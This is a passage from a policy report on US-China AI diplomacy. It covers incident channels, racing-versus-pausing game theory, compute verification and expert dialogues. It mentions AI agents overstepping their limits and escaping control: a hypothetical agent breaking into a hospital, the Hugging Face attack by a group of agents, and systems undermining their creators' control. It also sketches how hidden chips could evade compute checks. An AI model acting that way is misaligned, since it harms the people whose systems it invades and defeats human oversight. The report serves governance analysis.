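Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first time all three had met. In a joint statement they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The five recognised nuclear powers reaffirmed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

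The statement sets out no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks, and the Arms Control Association does not list AI among its contents. The statement's other main subjects were United Nations reform, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court. The three presidents therefore passed up an obvious chance to extend the 2024 promise on human control to Russia, although the new dialogue could still take up the issue.

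China's position on arms control may have softened a little. Beijing has traditionally refused to discuss it until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi didn't repeat that condition in his published remarks. However, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building weapons if he gave up 2,000, which he said would be hard for him. If his account is right, China may still be setting the old condition in private talks.

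### The November round and the Miami summit

Some experts had expected the dialogue's next round to take place around the Shenzhen summit. The presidents' meeting doesn't seem to have counted as that round, because Caixin reported on 24 November that the round was still due that month. UDN reported that it was set for 27 November, after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the round took place.

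Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the most realistic goal for the early rounds is for each side to explain what it considers dangerous and what it can do at home about those dangers. Other experts who spoke to VOA would count an exchange of information about recent incidents as a success. That goal is modest but useful, because officials who had already reviewed an old incident together would find it easier to discuss a new one.

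Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their unfinished business is mostly about trade. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide what happens to the truce. Neither government has publicly promised a text on AI for Miami, though Trump's guardrails would be a natural subject. Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The incident channel would be one such institution if it worked.

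### What does an incident channel need?

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake. For the channel to work, the company has to notice and tell the US government. American officials then have to decide that the case is serious enough to report, and send a message to a Chinese official who understands it. That official has to warn the hospital and anyone who might otherwise think the United States had attacked.

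The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is a misleading comparison because leaders using it could find out from their own armed forces what had happened. In an AI incident, the company often knows first, and even the company may need days to find out, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Parts of such a system exist. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But 15 days would be far too long in a crisis, the state office receiving the reports doesn't communicate with Beijing, and the law might not cover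 a break-in that injured nobody. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules mainly concern incidents in an operator's own systems, so they may not cover a developer whose AI agent has broken into someone else's.

The two governments have not published a rule on which incidents they must report to each other. Triolo suggests they would probably have to report an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

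A low threshold for sending messages would produce more of them, including many about trivial events, and each would reveal something about the sender's technology. But it would give both sides practice and allow warnings before anyone was hurt. If the two sides reported only disasters, the channel might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether to trust the first message.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Her distinction is sensible, but officials may not know in the first hours whether an intrusion was deliberate, so they may need to send a warning before they can classify it.

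Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Washington already has some of the skills needed at CAISI. In China, several laboratories and standards bodies do related work. But public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen summit.

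**Protection of secrets.** A full account of how an agent escaped would reveal to the other side what the model can do and which defences it defeated. Companies would also worry about trade secrets, and would report less if they expected their government to pass everything on. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The first message could include only that the program came from an American company, that the government had not ordered the intrusion, when the intrusion began, and which network addresses to block. Neither government has published rules on what to send or how the recipient may use it.

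Even with all four, the channel could not prove that a message was true. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. The recipient would have to judge the claim by the accompanying evidence and the sender's record, which is another reason to use the channel for small incidents.

Open-weight models would also make the channel less useful. Bessent says each side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But if a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, its developer may not know, and Beijing would then have nothing to report. The channel would be most useful for models that companies run on their own computers, because they can check the records.

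A crisis line also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though a military line existed. The September promise to improve military crisis communications therefore matters for AI too, because the armed forces would probably be the first to handle an AI agent's intrusion into a military network.

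### Chip controls in the same week

Washington's new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met at the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to the limits, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips.

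Bessent leads the dialogue, and his Treasury also helped write the chip rule. In his interview with CNBC, he praised the agreement on military AI, called Chinese models "dangerous", and said that American companies had to keep their lead. He saw no contradiction between these positions, because a promise to involve people in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". According to AsiaOne, he also said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few as they tried to build their own.

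His view is reasonable for the subjects under discussion so far. Neither country gives up any compute by answering a warning about a runaway agent, and both would suffer if either mistook an accident for an attack. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials used the AI talks to complain about American restrictions. In 2026 Beijing made its complaints elsewhere, much as Sun Chenghao had advised in May.

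The continued talks are weaker evidence that rivalry does not damage cooperation. The two governments kept talking partly because neither had yet had to make a major concession. Both presidents also had other reasons to keep the summit friendly, including the trade truce and, for Xi, his role as host. A detailed exchange about incidents or testing would require more trust, and officials in Beijing may hesitate to describe their models' weaknesses to a department that helps decide which chips China can get. The dialogue will face a harder test if China carries out its threat to retaliate before the next round.

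## Could the two countries agree to limit AI and check each other?

A limit on what either country may build would be harder to negotiate than an incident channel, because each government would have to give up something it wants and believe that the other was giving it up too.

### When would a country rather halt?

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the incentives. Two countries can each race to superintelligence or halt. Winning is worth 100 to a country, and losing to the rival is worth −50. If both halt, each gets 0. A catastrophe, such as loss of control, is worth −1,000 to each country, and it happens with probability p if either country races.

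Suppose a country knows that its rival has halted. Racing then has an expected payoff of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. This beats the 0 from halting only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. At a risk of 5%, racing alone is worth 45, so each country would break an agreement even if it was certain that the other would keep it.

When the risk is above 9%, each country does best to halt if the other halts, but to race if the other races. The danger exists even if only one country races, so a country that halts alone only gives up its chance of winning. (If both are equally likely to win, racing is better by 75(1 − p).) The outcome therefore depends on whether each country trusts the other to halt, and they need less trust as the risk rises.

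| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | How sure a country must be that its rival will halt |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 87% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 19% |

An agreement to limit AI will hold only if the leaders of both countries believe the risk is high. If one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%, the government that sees less risk will break the agreement.

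A second racer may also add to the danger. If it doubles the risk from p to 2p, joining a race is worth 25 − 2,050p, while halting and letting the rival race is worth −50 − 950p. If the rival races, halting is then the better choice once p exceeds about 7%. Above 9%, halting is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other. The risk would nearly double if each project had an independent chance of going wrong, but it would rise much less if only the first superintelligence mattered.

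### Models of a moratorium

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two countries face a problem of trust. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper bases this ranking partly on an assumption usually made by people who want to race, that superintelligence could defeat any army. A superintelligence that powerful could also defeat the army of the country that built it if that country lost control. The ranking also reflects the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home.

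This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence will be overwhelmingly powerful but sees little danger in building it quickly. However, governments may not rank the outcomes this way. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. American leaders who consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction would then build it.

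*Against racing to AGI* starts from a less hopeful ranking, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. With these values, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is more dangerous than this implies and that victory would bring less power, so they lower racing alone to 3 and a mutual race to 1. Even then, a country does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well either way if its rival holds back. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim, repeated in their later paper with Rendall, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

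Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interested states would pause. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, with none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. A racing state gains 0.15 in speed over one that pauses, and σ measures how far uncertainty about the technology could overturn a lead. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

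C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is its chance of losing if both make the same choice. A similar formula covers a rival that races. For evenly matched states, so that q is one half, the two formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Situation | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
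| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, leaders who think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good can agree to pause if they trust each other. If they think it would be nine times as bad, they would pause even without trust. Uncertainty about who would win makes a pause more likely, because a state that may not win has less reason to take the risk.

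A lead can prevent the agreement. Suppose that in the first row's case, where C is 2, one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the speed it would gain by racing. By the paper's formulas, the leader pauses whatever happens, but the trailing state races because it will probably lose otherwise. It would join the pause only if C were about 3.6 or more. This result gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's expectation that talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead.

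The "moratorium" in the model is much gentler than a ban, because a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. The model also assumes that any superintelligence this state builds is perfectly safe. It therefore describes careful development better than a halt, and it exaggerates what care can achieve. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control, but most of their evidence is open letters, American polls, and steps taken by Western governments, which show little about how Beijing sees the risk.

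### What could they agree to?

A modest agreement would cover how each country tests its models, one of Bessent's stated aims for the dialogue. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Shared tests would give the two governments a common way to describe a dangerous model without slowing anyone down. Any later limit would need that common description.

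Red lines would go further by forbidding particular abilities or uses. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed several, including one against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Such a rule would be harder to apply than to support, because a developer may not discover that its model can copy itself until after training it. Both governments would also have to accept the same test for whether a model had crossed the line.

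A third group of proposals would slow the frontier without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading American AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. The blogger thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that the signatories were asking for ways to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now.

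The signatories had a practical reason to go to Washington, since no company could risk slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The government had also shown that it could hold back individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. But a company can still use a delayed model privately to build the next one.

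In September Anthropic's chief executive set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could go wrong together. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers finally had models worth studying.

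His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.

3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and work out how to verify what they agree.

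Anthropic committed to the first step and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed American legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, Anthropic had sounded more open to a pause, saying it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other frontier developers verifiably did so too, according to BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026).

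Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe a narrower kind of pacing. Governments would define in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that passed that point would have reasons to move resources from its riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would sacrifice less than a general slowdown, but it depends on telling risky research from useful research inside a company, which a foreign government would find very hard to check. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

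The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter draft agreement in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely, while people kept using existing AI. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored site, and research that led towards superintelligence would be illegal. MIRI thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but accepted that governments lacked the political will. The ban in *AI 2040: Plan A* is narrower, since it covers only intelligence explosions.

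### How would they check?

An agreement would probably start with chips. People can copy a model or a training method onto a small drive, but a large training run needs thousands of physical machines, which inspectors can count. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) also expect the two countries to verify their promises mainly by tracking computing power.

First, each country would declare its large data centres, the chips in them and the big training runs it planned. Inspectors could check the declared chips against the records of the few factories that make them, and some inspectors could be based at those factories. In its first declaration, China would have to list smuggled chips it may not want to admit having, and Washington might have to promise not to punish anyone for them.

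Each side would then look for sites the other had not declared. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, so its cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. Spies, customs records and whistleblowers could help find smaller data centres.

Inspectors at a declared site would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras and seals. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a prohibited model. Chips usually exchange far more data with each other when training a large model than when serving customers, so a device on the network cables could detect training.

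The developer could also save fingerprints of the model at intervals during training. A fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if the model changes even slightly. Later, inspectors would pick a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them on machines that both countries trusted. A mismatch with the fingerprints would show that the developer had lied about what its chips were doing. Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the run, and they could do it inside a sealed facility so that nobody could take the model away.

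Chips could do some of the checking. A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to a coded message from a server at a known location. Because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Future chips could also record large training runs or prevent them from starting without permission.

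### What is ready?

Many of the tools such an agreement would need are not ready. The employees' letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up work on verification. RAND researchers who reviewed the main options in 2025 concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but many of the necessary devices had yet to be built or properly tested.

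| Method | What it can reveal | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power data and spying | Large data centres, but little about their use | In use |
| Declarations and site visits | The number of chips at known sites | Familiar from arms control, but the two countries have no AI agreement to apply them to |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains and tests its models | Begun at Anthropic |
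| Location checks | Whether a chip has moved | Nvidia had built optional software by late 2025 |
| Network devices and repeated training | Whether chips are training an undeclared model | Mostly research, without a serious test against a government trying to cheat |

The methods already in use could verify an agreement to declare the largest data centres, but not a promise about what happens inside them. Embedded evaluators come closest to checking activity inside a data centre, but Beijing has no reason to trust Americans working in an American company. China would want evaluators it had helped to choose, and American companies would fear that those people were spies.

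### What would escape?

A strict limit would be easier to break in secret than a loose one. Suppose a country hides 750 H100s in an ordinary warehouse, where they would need only about one megawatt of power. Running at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in less than six weeks. But they would need more than 50 years to complete a run 500 times as large, which is roughly the scale Epoch AI has estimated for the biggest runs of 2025. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete that run in five months, but it would be hard to hide.

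Slowing the frontier with a high limit on compute is therefore easier to check than banning everything above a low limit, but a high limit becomes less useful as methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years a developer could do within a fixed limit what would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research as MIRI proposes. Forbidden research is much harder to detect than a forbidden data centre, and enforcing a ban on it would require intrusive surveillance of scientists.

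A limit on training also wouldn't cover what people do with finished models. A company could run many thousands of copies of a strong model to do AI research without starting a large training run. An agreement aimed at the feedback loop would have to cover those copies too. Open-weight models would be the hardest to cover because nobody knows where all the copies are.

### What can nuclear arms control teach?

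The first nuclear arms agreements set limits on things each side could count from a distance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their number of long-range missile launchers, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. They did not limit warheads, and both then fitted several warheads to each missile. A limit on data centres could similarly lead companies to put more effort into improving algorithms, so that they get better models from the same chips.

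Later agreements went much further. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah to check what left the gates. Ten years earlier, few people would have expected either government to allow this. But China has never accepted a treaty limit on its nuclear arsenal, so its officials have much less experience with such inspections than Russian officials do.

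Most arms control fails because inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is complying also show its rival where to attack or what to copy, according to work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman discuss. Treaties work best when a weapon looks different from civilian equipment and is not widely used for other military or commercial purposes, which is true of missile silos but not of general-purpose AI.

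Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could limit projects to build superintelligence and check each other's compliance, because such projects would need enormous, recognisable data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This argument is less convincing in 2026 than it was in 2024, because the companies closest to superintelligence are approaching it through models that they also sell to banks, hospitals and armies, often from the same data centres. Separating the largest training sites from the sites that serve customers would help, and it would be useful to negotiate this early, before the two become even harder to separate.

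### Would either government accept a limit?

Trump doesn't want an agreement to limit AI now. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September, he answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

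These remarks seem to rule out an international AI authority while he is president. They leave more room for a deal between two governments, and he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi a day after rejecting global rules. Brundage and Werner argued in 2025 that a president who cares more about deals than about spreading liberal values might find a narrow agreement with China easier than his predecessors did. Shared tests or a red line could fit that description, but any limit on how fast American companies develop AI would conflict with his aim of winning.

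Beijing has not formally refused to slow AI development. But the state-run Global Times called Amodei's slowdown plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. China's foreign ministry called for an open approach and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation".

The complaint has some basis. Amodei wants coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing take the lead. China would therefore accept a new limit on its progress and get no relief from the export controls it already faces. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci adds that China is unlikely to negotiate with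 people who call it a grave danger. His advice to begin with what both countries stand to lose is sensible, but changing the tone would not make the terms fairer.

Washington could offer to license more H200s for Chinese data centres that let inspectors check how the chips are used. But Beijing would have to trust American hardware that contains monitoring features, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing would be more likely to accept monitoring devices that engineers from both countries could take apart than anything hidden inside an American chip.

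Supporters of an American lead worry instead that China would cheat while American companies obeyed. The damage would depend on how quickly someone noticed. If China secretly continued at the usual pace for three months, an American lead of seven months would shrink to four, and American companies could then resume. If American companies secretly continued for the same three months, China would end up ten months behind. Slow detection is therefore more dangerous for the country already behind, which gives Beijing a reason to want strong checks on American companies. In a fast feedback loop, though, three months could be decisive for either side.

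Katzke and Futerman expect fear of a renewed race and of war to be enough to enforce an agreement. That may be true while both governments fear superintelligence, but it is less likely after an election or a change of leadership, when a new government may think the danger was exaggerated. Smaller penalties agreed in advance, such as losing access to licensed chips, would be more credible than a threat of war.

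Other countries could also undermine a limit, though probably not soon. According to The Korea Times, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, so an agreement between the first two could cover most of it. They would still need help from the places that make the chips and chipmaking equipment, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

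The United States and China could test verification before they agree on any limit. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions in 1974, but it came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure the explosions. An AI version could use a few hundred older chips in a third country. Each side would train a harmless model there, secretly break the declared rules in some of the runs, and see whether the other side's engineers could identify those runs.

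## Is enough work being done on US-China relations and AI?

An experiment like that would need engineers who understand AI chips, negotiators who know how Beijing makes decisions, and officials with time to organise it. Some AI risk researchers think there are far too few such people. They accept that a lot of work goes into competing with China, such as designing and enforcing chip controls, and that a growing field works on making AI safe, but they say hardly anyone works on how competition and safety affect each other. For example, few people study whether a new chip rule makes a safety agreement less likely, or whether Beijing could accept a limit that American researchers propose.

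### The argument from neglect

80,000 Hours argues in its guide to China-related careers in AI that each country tends to do too little to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because it takes on all the disadvantages, including slower progress, but shares the benefit with everyone else. Governments have overcome this kind of problem before, when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. According to the guide, two rivals with different political systems are unlikely to do the same for AI without deliberate effort, and if few people are making that effort, each additional person could make an unusually large difference.

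The guide's best guess is that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full time on AI governance (research and policy on how societies should manage AI), and that fewer than 10% of them, or fewer than 100 people, are trying to improve coordination between China and the West.

The 10% comes from a small sample. In October 2021, 80,000 Hours counted 60 staff at two organisations, GovAI and the Partnership on AI, and found three who worked on China-related topics. That is 5%, which would mean 50 people out of 1,000. Finding one more or one fewer would have changed the estimate to 67 or 33. Both organisations are Western and neither specialises in China, so the sample misses the think tanks and Chinese universities where many of the relevant people work. On the other hand, someone who studies China's AI industry may be doing nothing to improve coordination.

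The guide now covers Chinese policies from 2025 and lists Chinese institutes as of 2026, but it still uses the 2021 estimate. That estimate predates ChatGPT, the October 2022 chip controls and the first official talks on AI.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count. By one rough tally of AI safety organisations, about 500 people were doing non-technical work in September 2025, though the tally missed many academics and Chinese groups. That is half the upper end of the guess for 2021, even though the field had grown since then, so the answer depends heavily on who is included. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. If each had ten regular participants from each side, they would involve up to 240 people, most of whom have other jobs. The number working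 full time on the problem may still be close to 100, but many more now give it part of their time.

The exact number of people working on this isn't very important. If each doubling of that number adds the same benefit, one extra person adds ten times as much to a field of 100 as to a field of 1,000. If the field has 300 people rather than the estimated 100, an extra person adds a third as much as the estimate implies, which could still be a lot if the problem is very important. But this assumes that more work produces more results. If progress depends mainly on whether the two presidents want a deal, even a tiny field could already be large enough.

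### What do the expert dialogues do?

Much of the existing work takes place in dialogues. Track 1 dialogues are between governments, Track 2 dialogues are between experts without official authority, and Track 1.5 dialogues mix officials with outsiders. The boundaries blur because Track 2 participants usually brief their governments afterwards, and Chinese participants need the Communist Party's permission to attend, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. Founders Pledge advises philanthropists and has helped fund several of these dialogues.

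The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a participant, says that officials don't have time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies. Outside experts have time for both, and governments can disown any of their ideas that fail. The dialogue has helped the two sides agree on what they mean by terms such as "autonomy", which is useful preparation for any written promise about military AI.

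The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists, produced the red lines proposed in Beijing in 2024 and the 2025 Shanghai statement that some AI systems already tend to undermine their creators' control. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* notes that the Beijing statement also had some corporate signatories. Corporate support matters because companies, unlike most academics, decide how to train the largest models.

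Other dialogues treat AI as one subject among several. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of a digital economy dialogue, which also covered semiconductors and mobile networks. Former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing for four days and agreed on recommendations for both governments. In August 2026, Chinese agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society, held their third Track 1.5 dialogue, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

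Unofficial contacts have also outlasted official ones. American and Chinese experts met in Thailand around the time of the only official AI talks under Biden, in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described their meeting as a deeper exchange. In March 2026, before Trump and Xi had agreed to new talks, researchers from the Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

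### Have they influenced governments?

The clearest case concerns military talks, which China cut off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), an NPR report, Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, recalls that the US government used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about what renewed talks could cover and who should attend. It then negotiated through official channels, and in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Beran is about to lead the National Committee, which organises such dialogues, so she has reason to think well of them, but her account is specific and describes what she did in office.

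Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, went further, telling NPR that the 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" between experts. The dialogues probably made the wording easier to agree on. The claim that the promise would have been impossible without them is less convincing, because neither government had to give up anything it wanted.

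A third case more closely resembles the danger that an AI accident could be mistaken for an attack. In 2020 some Chinese officers apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American official told Founders Pledge that China first raised this fear through unofficial dialogues, that the warning reached the Pentagon, and that American commanders then called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. If this is right, that exchange may have been worth more than everything else such dialogues produced that year. But the claim that the warning came through a dialogue depends on one unnamed official.

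Contact with foreigners may also have strengthened people in China who were already worried about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's AI safety body, to a small group of concerned Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures later took part in international events such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. China's own priorities also shaped CnAISDA, so it isn't simply a product of foreign persuasion.

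During the Cold War, experts helped solve a technical problem that had blocked a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union rejected American inspectors, but without them it was hard to tell a secret test from an earthquake. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which brought together experts from both sides, suggested sealed "black box" earthquake detectors instead. Governments never used the boxes for this purpose, but the idea helped restart the negotiations that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. An AI agreement needs similar inventions, because much of the technology for checking compliance is unfinished.

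Statistical evidence adds little to these cases. Founders Pledge cites a study in which official mediation of conflicts was 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it, but warns against relying on the result. Unofficial talks may be more common in conflicts that are easier to settle.

In the American and Chinese cases, dialogue helped governments do things they were already willing to do. That is valuable, but it gives little reason to expect experts to persuade either government to accept a limit on AI that it opposes.

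### Which shortages matter most?

Few people know both China and advanced AI well. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, an older 80,000 Hours guide, set a target of at least ten people with three years' experience of studying the relevant topics or living in China, four of whom would work on AI. That target was for the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and it is weak evidence of what the US and Chinese governments need in 2026.

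Security rules make this shortage harder to fix. Living in China or having close Chinese contacts can make it more difficult to get an American security clearance, so the people who understand Beijing best may be unable to work in the offices that most need them. Studying abroad can also rule people out of some Chinese government jobs. Even specialists struggle to see how Beijing works from outside. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan maps the Chinese agencies responsible for AI but warns that parts of his account are informed speculation because the agencies' internal politics are hard to follow.

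The shortage inside government looks more serious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, calls it an "expertise-authority gap" because the people who can test frontier models are not the ones with power. CAISI has more of this expertise than any other part of the US government, and five leading American companies let it evaluate their models. But they do so voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop a release. The President listens to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the dialogue with China, but Bessent has only a small staff, in a department that has not traditionally dealt with AI.

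Politics has widened the gap. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations, although its assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared in July. The United States also has experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024. They would be useful in talks about keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists, but much of what they know is classified.

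China has a similar problem, because several ministries, the internet regulator, the security services and the armed forces all have a say over AI, but no single body has clear authority to judge how dangerous a frontier model is. An American tester might have no real counterpart. Asia Society thinks the 2024 talks lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats ran them instead of institutions with technical skill and authority. The change of US president also mattered, but a dialogue with permanent technical staff would have been harder to abandon.

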